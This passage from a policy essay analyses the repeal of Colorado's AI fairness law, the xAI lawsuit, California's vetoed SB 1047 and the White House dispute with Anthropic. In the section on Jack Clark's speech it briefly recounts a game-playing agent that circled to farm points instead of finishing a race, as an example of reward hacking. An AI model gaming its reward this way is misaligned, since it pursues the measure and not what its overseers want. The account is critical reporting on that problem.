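Polis called a special session for August 2025. One bill would have replaced most of the act with light disclosure rules, but legislators could only agree to delay the act's start date from February 1 to June 30, 2026.

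The ideological objection became prominent when the delay was already under discussion. On the day the special session opened, Americans for Tax Reform accused Rodriguez's replacement bill of imposing "woke disclosure rules" in *Colorado Lawmakers Admit They Were Wrong on AI*. The conservative group's example was a duty to list the data that a housing program considers and the 20 personal characteristics that most influenced its output. That duty would have helped rejected tenants of any race, so the group was applying "woke" to an ordinary transparency rule. It also complained about developers' liability in the same passage.

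David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House adviser on AI, took up the charge that autumn, arguing that developers could comply with Colorado's law only by adding a "DEI layer" to their models. In December, Trump's order against state AI regulation named the law.

Adam Thierer, the R Street analyst who had accused Biden of politicizing AI, argued that state "woke AI" laws could have a wider effect than Trump's July 2025 order, which covered only models that the federal government buys. A state can regulate the private market, and a developer that sells one model nationwide may build it to suit the strictest state, so a fairness law in one liberal state could affect users everywhere.

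That is a problem with state regulation of a national product, but Colorado's act limited it by applying a developer's duty of care only to the "intended and contracted uses" of a high-risk system. A company could change its hiring product, or forbid customers to use a general chatbot for hiring decisions, without changing the chatbot's answers for everyone else.

The cost objection therefore came more than a year before the "woke AI" objection. Rufo and Carl had used "woke AI" against Biden's equity order in February 2023, so the label already existed when Colorado passed its law. But the law's main opponents in 2024 relied on other arguments, perhaps because the people they had to persuade were Democrats.

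### xAI's lawsuit

On April 9, 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued Weiser in federal court, arguing mainly that the act violated the First Amendment. xAI claimed that a language model's output is its developer's speech, and that the act would make it alter its chatbot, Grok, to avoid outputs that disadvantage protected groups, except where the state approves of the disadvantage. Colorado would therefore, it argued, be compelling xAI to express the state's views on "racial justice in particular". The company also argued that the act regulated business outside Colorado, was too vague, and violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection.

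xAI had to show that the act applied to Grok at all. Its terms for consumers ban high-stakes automated decisions about credit, jobs or housing, but its terms for businesses have no such explicit ban, and the company was gaining customers in lending, insurance and housing.

Some of the evidence xAI cited to show that AI systems carry ideological bias came from rival chatbots, which mentioned that walking saves fuel when asked about walking or driving to get gas. No duty in SB 24-205 would have applied to that answer.

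The act also had a clause excluding any obligation that adversely affects anyone's freedom of speech. Such a clause can't save an unconstitutional law by itself, but it gives a court a reason to read the law's duties narrowly. Supporters of antidiscrimination law can also cite *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), in which the Supreme Court observed that a ban on discriminatory hiring can require an employer to take down a "White Applicants Only" sign without becoming a regulation of speech. A program's rejection of an applicant seems closer to the hiring decision than to the sign. The speech claim seems more plausible against the disclosure duties, which would have required xAI to publish statements about discrimination that it did not want to make.

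### The Justice Department's equal protection argument

The Justice Department asked to join the suit on April 24, and the judge agreed the same day. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* described this as the Trump administration's first move in court to limit state regulation of AI.

In the Justice Department (2026) announcement, Harmeet Dhillon, who heads the Civil Rights Division, said it was illegal to make AI companies "infect their products with woke DEI ideology". Brett Shumate, who heads the Civil Division, said laws like Colorado's force models to "produce false results". He also spoke of winning the AI race, so the announcement combined the cultural complaint with the economic one.

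The department's legal argument is more careful than the slogan. The Fourteenth Amendment forbids a state to treat people differently by race without an exceptionally strong reason. Colorado's law made companies responsible for unintended disparities. The department argued that, to protect themselves, companies would have to monitor results by race and sex and adjust their systems until the disparities disappeared. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* quotes the department as saying that "demographic calibration becomes the standard for compliance". On this view, the state would be pushing private companies to discriminate, and the law's diversity exemption would protect them when the state favored the result.

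The magazine The American Conservative argued that when mortgages or jobs are limited, an algorithm that favors one group must disfavor another. It also mentioned Harvard, where the Supreme Court ended race-conscious admissions in 2023.

Colorado has not yet answered these claims in court because both sides agreed to suspend the case. Weiser's office declined to comment on the intervention, according to a report carried by 93.5 The Lloyd. Weiser was an awkward defendant because xAI could quote his criticisms of the act at length in its complaint. In December 2025, however, he had promised to fight Trump's order if the administration used it to withhold money from Colorado.

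Civil rights lawyers have long answered the general argument by saying that disparate impact law requires employers to justify unequal results, not to equalize them. Comparing results by race can reveal a bad test, they say, and replacing it with a better one treats every later applicant alike. Colorado's definition fit this reply because it covered only "unlawful" treatment or impact, which left the usual defenses in place.

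The courts have not fully settled whether disparate impact law can conflict with equal protection. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against New Haven, which had thrown out a promotion exam for firefighters because too few Black candidates scored well. The Court decided the case under the federal employment discrimination statute and left the constitutional question open.

The diversity exemption is harder for Colorado to defend. It narrowed only this one act, and anyone passed over because of race could still sue under older civil rights laws, so the exemption did not make discrimination legal. But the attorney general would have treated a preference meant to increase diversity more leniently than other preferences, and a court skeptical of racial classifications would probably focus on that difference.

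### Would the law have forced "false results"?

A model that ranks applicants predicts who will do well. The charge of false results is that a company would have to replace accurate predictions with inaccurate ones to make results equal across groups. Whether this happens depends on why the groups' results differed.

For example, an employer might have 80 jobs and 200 applicants, half from group A and half from group B. If its program selects 50 people from A and 30 from B, B's selection rate is 0.6 times A's. The employer could then change the program to select 40 from each group.

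In one version of the story, the program selected exactly the people who would do the job well, 50 from A and 30 from B. Equalizing the selection rates would then mean rejecting ten capable people from A and hiring ten people from B who would struggle.

In another version, 40 people in each group would do the job well, but the program deducts points for gaps in employment. The gaps are unrelated to performance, and they are more common in B because more of its members have taken time off to care for children. Because of the deduction, the program rejects ten capable people in B and selects ten people from A who will struggle. When the employer removes the deduction, the program selects all 80 capable applicants.

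| | Program was accurate | Program penalized irrelevant gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Capable applicants, A and B | 50 and 30 | 40 and 40 |
| Selected at first, A and B | 50 and 30 | 50 and 30 |
| Successful hires at first | 80 of 80 | 70 of 80 |
| Selected after the change, A and B | 40 and 40 | 40 and 40 |
| Successful hires after the change | 70 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| Correct decisions about all 200 applicants | Fall from 100% to 90% | Rise from 90% to 100% |

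Real programs also make other mistakes, which would shrink both effects. The critics are right about the accurate program but not the other. SB 24-205's impact assessment was meant to prompt an employer to find out which of the two programs it had.

Employers often judge a program by how well it matches their past decisions. If managers also used to mark people down for employment gaps, the biased program will match their records, and removing the deduction will make it look less accurate. The corrected results would be "false" only in the sense that they differ from what the managers decided before.

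The act did not require any employer to equalize selection rates. An employer with the accurate program could have kept it and defended it as job-related. The Justice Department's stronger argument is that a cautious company might equalize rates anyway, because proving that a program is job-related costs more than adjusting it. That could well happen, but nobody knows how often it would have happened in Colorado, since no company ever had to comply with the act.

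### The replacement

After the special session failed to produce a rewrite, Polis convened a working group of technology companies, consumer advocates, hospitals and school districts. On March 17, 2026, the group published a draft that removed the duty to mitigate algorithmic discrimination. Rodriguez and his cosponsors introduced SB 26-189 on May 1, and Polis signed it on May 14, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026).

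The Senate approved it 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6. Democrats held 23 of the 35 Senate seats and 43 of the 65 House seats, so at least 11 of the 12 Republican senators and at least 14 of the 22 Republican representatives must have voted for it, along with most Democrats. FastDemocracy's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) lists among the cosponsors the Republican senators Cleave Simpson and Barbara Kirkmeyer and the Democrat Brianna Titone, who had sponsored the 2024 law in the House.

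The table's list of changes is based on the legislature's summary and Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026).

| | SB 24-205 (2024) | SB 26-189 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Duty of care against algorithmic discrimination | Developers and deployers | Dropped; existing discrimination law applies |
| Risk management policy, impact assessment and annual review | Required of deployers | Dropped |
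| Developer's documents for deployers | Include discrimination risks and how the developer tested for them | Intended uses, categories of training data, limits and instructions |
| Notice that a system is in use | Required | Required |
| After an adverse decision | Reasons, correction of data and an appeal | Description of the system's role within 30 days, correction of data and human review |
| Legal services | Covered | Not covered |
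| Chance to fix a violation | A defense for companies that found it themselves | 60 days' notice before the attorney general sues, where a fix is possible, until 2030 |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only |

The new law is broader in a few respects. It applies to any technology that processes personal data and computes an output used to materially influence a decision, so it can cover an old-fashioned scoring formula as well as AI. It also voids contracts in which one company agrees to cover liability that another incurs through its own discrimination.

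The largest loss in the new act is the requirement that companies test their software for discrimination, though they remain liable for discrimination under older laws. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* lists the duty of care and the risk management programs among the important protections that legislators removed. A rejected applicant can now learn that software played a part, correct an error and ask for a human review. But applicants can't tell from this whether the software rejects one group more often than another, because each sees only their own result.

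### Where the lawsuit stands

Three days after the Justice Department joined the case, a magistrate judge granted the parties' joint request for a pause. The state may not investigate or take other enforcement action until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's planned motion for a preliminary injunction, and it may not later enforce the law against violations that occurred before then. The order covers SB 24-205 and any law that replaced it in the same session. xAI has 28 days to file the motion after Colorado adopts its final rules.

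SB 26-189 takes effect on January 1, 2027. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported that the attorney general had scheduled a hearing on the rules for October 26. By mid-November, the lawsuit's docket showed no motion for an injunction and no ruling on any constitutional claim. The replacement law, which is weaker than the original, may therefore be unenforceable when it takes effect.

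The Trump administration still objects to Colorado's law after the rewrite. On July 1 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, proposed a policy statement on the "suppression of accuracy" in AI. It cited the repealed act as an example of a state making companies embed ideological bias, and said the new one "poses many of the same concerns" because liability for discrimination pressures developers to alter their models' outputs. Colorado's older discrimination laws, which SB 26-189 applies to AI, create the same pressure. Taken to its conclusion, the FTC's argument is an objection to disparate impact liability in general, so redrafting an AI law would not resolve it.

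### Why the law fell

Cost almost entirely explains the delay. Democrats who talked about innovation and business took every major step toward it, from the signing letter to the joint request of May 2025. Cost probably explains most of the replacement too. Rodriguez told fellow lawmakers on May 5, 2026, that the original law could not withstand the "massive amounts of money" that technology companies were spending, according to Westword's *"Massive Amounts of Money" Doomed Colorado's Landmark 2024 AI Law, Says Sponsor*. At the signing, he described his old law more gently as "pretty aggressive", CBS News (2026) reported. Even The American Conservative, while endorsing Dhillon's argument, attributed Democrats' second thoughts to slow job growth and discontented businesses.

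Ideology may have influenced which provisions Colorado dropped. The working group removed the duty of care three months after Trump's order had singled it out. If paperwork had been the only concern, legislators could have kept the duty and simplified the forms. Federal pressure gave them another reason to remove it, but is not needed to explain the choice, because businesses also feared liability and Polis had disliked a rule about unintended results since 2024.

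Of the explanations for the act's replacement, xAI's lawsuit is the weakest. The working group's draft, published 23 days before xAI sued, already contained the main concession. The parties then asked for the pause partly because they expected legislators to replace the act. The lawsuit has had more effect since the replacement, because it has kept the new law from becoming enforceable on schedule.

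### Evidence on merging

The people who attacked SB 24-205 as "woke" rarely mentioned doomers or catastrophe, and the law did not address catastrophic risk. Musk is an especially clear example of someone who separates AI fairness from AI safety. He publicly supported SB 1047, California's frontier safety bill, in 2024, and his company sued over Colorado's fairness rule in 2026. Sacks and Thierer are more plausible examples of people who merge the two, since both also oppose much state regulation of AI on other grounds.

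The constitutional argument about race and the FTC's theory of suppressed accuracy both target rules about unequal outcomes, and neither would be of much use against a duty to report a dangerous model. Fairness and safety laws also fared differently. Colorado dropped its law's duty to prevent discrimination in the same spring that New York finished revising its frontier AI law, and California's frontier law was already in force.

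In 2026, however, Connecticut passed a single act containing both fairness rules and a frontier safety measure. It bars employers from blaming an automated system for discrimination, lets courts give credit for bias testing, and protects whistleblowers at frontier developers. Elsewhere, fairness rules shrank or failed, and Texas legislators limited liability to intentional discrimination.

The roll calls are weak evidence of voters' views, but they do not show a simple party divide over fairness rules. Half of Colorado's Republican senators supported the strict version, and nearly all Democrats supported the weak one. Both parties objected to a patchwork of state laws. That objection, unlike the charge of wokeness, applies just as easily to frontier safety rules.

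## California's SB 1047 and the charges of doomerism and regulatory capture

In August 2024, three months after Colorado's governor signed a fairness rule, California's legislature passed a frontier safety bill, SB 1047. Governor Newsom vetoed it on September 29. Opponents said the bill was based on speculation about rogue machines and that it would shield the biggest AI companies from competition. Both charges were about a year old by then, and neither had started out as partisan.

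### Where the charges came from

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI labs for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The signatories, including Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused.

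On May 30 the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, released a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) reported that more than 350 people had signed it, including OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman and Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis.

Two weeks earlier, Altman had told a Senate subcommittee that a new federal agency should license the most capable models, and that new rules should not stifle small companies or open-source projects. But a licensing requirement is a barrier to entry, and Altman's company was the best placed to get a license.

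The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen combined the two charges that June in an essay, "Why AI Will Save the World". "Doomer" was already slang for people who expected oil shortages or climate change to end civilization, and Andreessen applied it to people who feared that AI would kill everyone. He borrowed an economist's story about Prohibition, in which Baptists supported the ban on alcohol out of principle and bootleggers got rich from it. He argued that the Baptists of AI are sincere doomers and the bootleggers are executives who end up with "regulatory capture, insulation from competition, the formation of a cartel", as SiliconANGLE (2023) quoted him.

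Andreessen also attacked people who wanted to restrict what AI systems may say, a complaint close to the one about "woke" chatbots. The headline of Fortune's *‘Don’t let the thought police suppress A.I.,’ argues Marc Andreessen* (2023) put "thought police" and "doomers" side by side. In a manifesto that October, he listed both "tech ethics" and existential risk among his enemies, according to Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023). At least one influential investor was therefore treating both camps as a single opponent before any state had passed a frontier bill.

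Two well-known AI researchers made the capture charge that autumn. Andrew Ng, who had cofounded Google's deep learning team, said that large technology companies were encouraging fear of extinction because they did not want to compete with open-source AI. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Hassabis and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, of trying to capture regulation through lobbying. Meta gave its models away and stood to lose from rules against doing so, and Andreessen's firm had invested in startups that such rules might burden. These interests don't refute the argument, but they expose LeCun and Andreessen to the same suspicion as Altman.

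In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by the Facebook cofounder Dustin Moskovitz, was paying through an intermediary for AI policy fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. Critics inferred that the foundation, which had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic, was steering Congress to focus on the risk of human extinction and to favor licensing rules that would benefit those companies. Paying for staff gives a funder influence over which subjects get attention, but to show regulatory capture, a critic would also have to find a rule that the fellows influenced and a company that gained from it.

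### The same complaint from the left

AI ethics scholars had attacked talk of extinction before Andreessen did. The pause letter cited a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, known as "Stochastic Parrots". Three days after the letter appeared, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) called it "fearmongering and AI hype" in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They said the letter served longtermism, which they described as a dangerous ideology that ignores the harm AI systems do now. Their examples of present harm were worker exploitation, data theft, the spread of synthetic media that reproduces "systems of oppression", and the concentration of power in a few hands.

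One of the four, Margaret Mitchell, also told Reuters that the letter promoted a narrative that "benefits the supporters" of the Future of Life Institute, whose major donors included Musk's foundation (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*). "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," she said.

These scholars and Andreessen all held the letter in contempt, but they disagreed about regulation. Gebru and colleagues wanted rules requiring companies to document their training data, disclose how they build their models and answer for what their products generate, while Andreessen wanted companies to build as fast as they liked. The scholars' phrase was useful even to people with no interest in the regulation they wanted, and Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* put "Fearmongering" in its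 headline.

### What SB 1047 would have required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill in February 2024. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to "covered models", those trained with more than 10^26 operations, the figure in Biden's order, using computing power that cost more than $100 million. A company that fine-tuned a covered model (trained it further on new data) took over as its developer if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations costing more than $10 million.

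The bill required developers to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm". Colorado had just adopted the same standard of care for discrimination. Critical harm included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from acts that a model carried out with limited human oversight and that would be crimes if a human committed them. The definition covered other harms of similar gravity but excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

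Before training began, the developer had to protect the model against theft, write and publish a safety and security protocol, and be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of training and of every copy under its control. Before release, it had to test whether the model could cause or materially enable critical harm, and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk. An independent auditor had to check compliance every year from 2026, and the developer had to report any safety incident to the attorney general within 72 hours. Companies that rented out very large computing clusters had to identify customers who bought enough capacity to train a covered model.

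Under SB 1047, the attorney general could sue for damages and court orders. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the fine could reach 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute, and 30 percent for later violations. For a model at the bill's $100 million threshold, that meant up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. SB 53, the milder law that Newsom signed a year later, has much lower fines and does not require developers to be able to shut a model down.

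The charge of doomerism fairly described some of the bill's backers. One of its three official sponsors was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had released the extinction statement. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in their analysis of the bill (*SB 1047 (Wiener)*, 2024), called it a strong framework for oversight in the face of "human extinction", quoting a letter from AI company employees. They also noted that the most advanced models of the time used about a tenth of the computing power at which the bill would apply, so the legislature was regulating products that nobody had yet built.

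But as with SB 53, people could support the bill without believing that AI might cause human extinction. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world and cost businesses billions of dollars. If an accident could do that, a deliberate attack could plausibly cause $500 million of damage. The claim that an AI model would contribute materially to such an attack was speculative.

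### How legislators amended it

Early drafts exempted a developer from most duties if it certified, before training, that a model had no hazardous capabilities. The California Chamber of Commerce called this a "catch-22" because there was no model to test yet. In June the Assembly committee removed the exemption and applied the duties to every covered model. It also narrowed the shutdown duty, which open-source developers had read as an order to build a kill switch into software they were giving away.

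The August amendments mostly favored developers:

| | Committee's version, June 2024 | Bill as passed, August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | "Reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk | Reasonable care |
| Oversight | New Frontier Model Division under a five-member board | Existing agency writes rules, which a nine-member board approves |
| Yearly report on compliance | Certified under penalty of perjury | Signed statement |
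| Outside audits | From 2028 | From 2026 |
| Fine-tuning that makes a company a developer | 3 × 10^25 operations | The same, if it also costs more than $10 million |
| Sale of access to models | Uniform public prices, no anticompetitive discrimination | No such clause |

Anthropic had asked in July for several changes, including the removal of the new division and tighter limits on enforcement before any harm occurred. After the amendments, Amodei wrote to Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", according to TechYes. Ari Kagan of the AI company Momentum had told legislators in July that the bill was needed to prevent an AI disaster comparable to Chernobyl, but in August he said that dropping the division weakened the bill, though he still wanted it to pass, CalMatters (2024) reported.

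### The two coalitions

Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill. So did the startup incubator Y Combinator, Andreessen Horowitz and the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who advised President Biden. They argued that compliance would be expensive, especially for startups, and that fear of liability would discourage companies from releasing open models. After the vote, Meta said the bill "is well intended but not ready to become law". OpenAI said that safety rules should come from Congress. Wiener replied that he agreed and probably would not have proposed SB 1047 if Congress had acted. He called the warning that companies would leave California "tired", because people had said the same about the state's privacy law in 2018.

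Some opponents did accuse the bill of doomerism. LeCun wrote that it rested on an illusion of existential risk spread by a few think tanks. Representative Zoe Lofgren, a Democrat whose district includes part of Silicon Valley, complained to Wiener that the bill was skewed toward hypothetical existential risks and largely ignored demonstrated ones, such as misinformation and discrimination. She was making an argument close to that of Gebru and colleagues against a bill that the technology industry also wanted to stop.

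Eight California Democrats in Congress urged Newsom to veto the bill. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, called it "well-intentioned but ill informed". Reuters' *Contentious California AI bill passes legislature, awaits governor's signature* (2024) reported both her opposition and Musk's support. Party loyalty would not have predicted these positions, since Musk had by then endorsed Trump for president.

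The supporters were just as mixed. They included Bengio, former OpenAI employees who had become whistleblowers and, in September, more than 100 current and former employees of the leading AI companies. The Screen Actors Guild also backed the bill, according to Dark Reading's *Calif. Gov. Vetoes AI Safety Bill Aimed at Big Tech Players*. The Assembly committee's list of supporters included California's service employees' union, the Latino Community Foundation and several AI safety research groups. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, offered to support the bill if legislators amended it. Many of these organizations had no stake in theories about superintelligence, but a union or a civil liberties group may welcome almost any rule that makes large technology companies accountable to the state.

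### The votes and the veto

The Senate first passed the bill 32 to 1 in May. The Assembly approved it 48 to 15 on August 28, by CalMatters' count, and the Senate accepted the amended version 29 to 9 the next day.

Democrats held 62 of the 80 Assembly seats, and at least one Republican, Devon Mathis, was among the 48 members who voted for the bill, so at least 15 Democrats must have voted no or not voted. "It's time that Big Tech plays by some kind of a rule," Mathis said during the debate, according to ABC News' *California advances landmark legislation to regulate large AI models*.

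The last Senate vote was closer to a party split. Democrats had 31 of the 40 seats and Republicans nine (California State Senate, 2024). But Senator Scott Wiener's office described the vote as bipartisan in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*. If so, at least one Republican voted yes, so at least one of the nine opponents must have been a Democrat.

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), the governor objected to how the bill chose its targets but accepted neither charge. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he rejected the view that there was "no problem here to solve". He wrote that because the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, it could give the public a "false sense of security" while smaller, specialized models turned out to be equally dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict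 standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large model, without considering whether the system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data.

These reasons support different kinds of law. If small models can be just as dangerous, a legislature should cover more developers, which startups and their investors badly wanted to avoid. The point about high-risk settings suits a fairness rule better than a frontier rule. A fairness rule addresses the danger of using software to decide who gets a job or a loan, while a general chatbot that explains how to make a pathogen is dangerous wherever someone uses it.

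The California Chamber of Commerce had made the same point in June, when it complained that the bill "regulates AI technology as opposed to its high-risk applications". Ghaffary (2024) reported that OpenAI, Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz all had registered lobbyists working on the bill. The veto message does not show whether Newsom found the industry's argument convincing or merely convenient. He had signed 17 other AI bills within a month, so he was not opposed to regulating AI in general. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund called the veto an "unnecessary and dangerous gamble with the public's safety" in a statement that Senator Scott Wiener's office published.

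### Testing the charge of capture

If companies shape a rule for their own benefit, there are usually signs of it. The rule raises their rivals' costs more than their own. They or their allies write the text, and its thresholds don't affect their own business. They also lobby for the rule, or at least don't pay people to defeat it.

The evidence on costs is mixed. If protocols, tests and audits cost each covered developer $5 million a year, that would equal 5 percent of training spending for a company that spends $100 million and 0.5 percent for one that spends $1 billion. A startup that spends $20 million would be exempt and pay nothing. Like SB 53, the bill would thus have burdened growing challengers most, not the small startups that opponents mentioned most often.

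The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, told the Assembly committee that the bill favored the largest existing models and products derived from them over new ones, and so would "entrench the largest incumbent players". The draft did exempt derivative models from most of its requirements. Committee staff regarded this as a loophole because a developer could have copied its own model to other machines and called the copy a derivative, and the committee closed the loophole.

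Advocacy groups, not AI companies, officially sponsored the bill. Anthropic influenced the final text, but the changes it requested loosened the bill's requirements for every large developer, including its competitors. Removing the pricing clause looks more like a favor to incumbents. That clause would have stopped a company from charging some customers more than others to hurt competition, and startups that build on another company's model would have benefited most.

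The bill's thresholds are evidence against the charge of regulatory capture, because they covered the companies the bill was accused of favoring and almost nobody else. Those companies had already promised the Biden administration to manage AI risks, and SB 1047 would have turned these voluntary promises into legal duties, as Fortune (2024) explained. Google and OpenAI, two of the three companies whose leaders LeCun had accused of seeking capture, then fought the bill. The third, Anthropic, gave it lukewarm support after securing changes to it.

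On this evidence, the charge of regulatory capture is wrong about who wanted SB 1047 and why. It fits Altman's 2023 licensing proposal better, because a licensing system bars companies from competing without a permit, and SB 1047 required no permit. OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 in 2024 doesn't rule out regulatory capture as a motive for the earlier proposal, since a company can dislike a state liability law and still want federal licensing.

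### Open-weight models and the moving threshold

The charge holds up best for open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to run, copy and modify. OpenAI can watch how customers use its closed models, cut off those who misuse them and fix faults later. Meta can't do any of this once people have downloaded its Llama models.

SB 1047 made the original developer responsible for copies that other people had modified, unless they did enough fine-tuning to become developers themselves. Under the June version, someone could add nearly a third as much training as the model had originally received, and the original developer would still be responsible. The Assembly committee's staff, who favored the bill, doubted that any developer could guarantee safety under those conditions. OpenAI had said that customers could start to change a model's behavior with 50 to 100 examples,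 which the staff put at roughly 200,000 tokens, or fragments of text. GPT-4 was trained on about 13 trillion tokens, according to leaked figures, so those examples would equal about one part in 65 million of its training data.

A cautious company might therefore have kept its weights private. Startups and universities that relied on free models would then have lost their main alternative to OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and would have had to buy access from closed developers. The bill would have bound only the largest developers and cost startups and universities nothing directly. But it could still have favored closed developers over companies that released their weights, and over everyone who relied on those companies' models.

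Supporters could point to several limits in the final text. It required reasonable care rather than a guarantee, developers didn't have to be able to shut down copies outside their control, and one of the nine board members had to come from the open-source community. More basically, supporters argue that the extra burden matches an extra risk. A company that discovers its closed model helps people make a weapon can withdraw the model, but published weights can never be withdrawn, which is a good reason to test them more carefully before release. This justifies the burden, but closed developers would still have benefited. Since two of the three main beneficiaries lobbied against the bill, that benefit is better described as a side effect than as capture.

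Critics also feared that officials would lower the thresholds once a regulator existed. From 2027 the state's Government Operations Agency could have changed the threshold for computing operations, but the $100 million floor was fixed in the statute, except for inflation adjustments. Because a model had to meet both thresholds to be covered, the floor would have prevented most of what critics feared.

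For example, suppose that 10^26 operations cost $100 million. If the agency lowered its threshold to 10^25 operations, a model of that size would still be exempt because it would cost only $10 million to train. If computing later became four times cheaper, 10^26 operations would cost $25 million, and the effective threshold would rise to 4 × 10^26 operations. The committee's staff saw this as a weakness, because legislators would have to pass a new law if cheaper models became dangerous.

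A later legislature could have lowered the threshold for coverage, and Newsom's remark about small models gave it a reason to. Instead, California and New York have so far reserved the main duties in their frontier laws for companies with large revenues.

### A fairness bill in the same session

The California legislature considered SB 1047 and an AI fairness bill at the same time. The fairness bill came from Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the Democrat who chaired the committee that amended SB 1047 in June. It would have banned discriminatory AI in housing, finance, insurance, health care and other fields, with a fine of $25,000 for each violation. A Senate committee narrowed it to employment, and Bauer-Kahan withdrew it, according to KQED. She promised to introduce a stronger bill the following year.

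The fairness bill and SB 1047 failed within about a month of each other, but in different ways. A committee narrowed the fairness bill and its author gave it up, while the governor vetoed SB 1047 after both chambers had passed it, though he said he shared its aim. Their shared failure is therefore weak evidence that the two labels had merged. The legal texts were also separate. SB 1047 imposed no duty concerning discrimination, and it mentioned fairness only in a plan for a public computing cluster that would support AI that is "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable".

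A critic could have quoted that phrase as an example of "woke AI", and somebody may have, but the opposition's case was different. Meta's statement, the trade associations' arguments in the committee's analysis and Newsom's veto message are about cost, liability, open models and the choice of targets, and none of them contains the word "woke".

The critics of fairness rules and safety rules overlapped more than the labels they used. The Chamber of Progress and the Consumer Technology Association opposed both Colorado's fairness rule and SB 1047, mainly because of their expected effects on innovation. Andreessen had already put tech ethics and existential risk on one list of enemies. Musk, by contrast, treated the two kinds of rule differently. The charge of regulatory capture continued after the bill failed, and David Sacks, as White House adviser, later made it against Anthropic, the only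 leading developer that had come close to endorsing SB 1047.

The case offers little evidence about voters. Among politicians, the bill's most prominent opponents were California Democrats, and a Republican spoke for it on the Assembly floor. In 2024, legislators' views of "doomers" still depended less on party than on their ties to Silicon Valley and their trust in its companies.

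## The White House campaign against Anthropic

In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, applied both labels to Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He accused the company of using fear to capture regulation, and six days later of trying to bring in "Woke AI" through state laws. In 2026 the administration and Anthropic also clashed over a military contract and the release of the company's most powerful models.

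### The exchange of October 2025

On October 13, Jack Clark, an Anthropic cofounder who then headed its policy work, published *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025), a speech he had given in Berkeley. He compared the public to a child who is frightened by shapes in a dark bedroom, then turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes. With AI, he wrote, people find "true creatures" instead. He expected the technology to go further than almost anyone thought, and said he was "deeply afraid".

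One of his reasons was an experiment from 2016, when he worked at OpenAI. Researchers trained a program to play a boat racing game for points. The boat went round in circles, hitting walls and catching fire, because this earned more points than finishing the race. Clark argued that language models pose the same problem, since their developers also reward them for an imperfect measure of what people want. He added that models were starting to help build their successors.

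His policy requests were mild. He wanted the public to make companies publish data on jobs, children's mental health and misaligned systems. The essay did not discuss discrimination.

Sacks replied the next day on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also called it "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy", which he said was hurting startups, as Pietsch reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (2025). According to The Decoder, Clark found the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration on many issues.

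Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, made the charge partisan by saying that the AI safety lobby had traditionally sided with the left. He also accused an "AI safety industrial complex" of using its influence in California to make law for the whole country. Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, quoted him and noted that Anthropic was the only major AI developer to have backed SB 53, California's frontier safety law.

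On October 20 Reid Hoffman, a LinkedIn cofounder and major Democratic donor whose venture capital firm had invested in Anthropic, called the company "one of the good guys". Sacks answered that the real issue was Anthropic's "agenda to backdoor Woke AI and other AI regulations" through Democratic states such as California, according to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*. Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with Anthropic, sided with Sacks.

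### How Sacks got from SB 53 to "woke AI"

Sacks had explained his reasoning on October 3 on *All-In*, the podcast he hosts with three other investors. In Speak AI's transcript, *Biggest LBO Ever, SPAC 2.0, Open Source AI Models*, he describes SB 53 as less intrusive than SB 1047, the bill Governor Newsom had vetoed. He said that if the states wanted only safety risk reporting, it would be red tape but "wouldn't be so bad".

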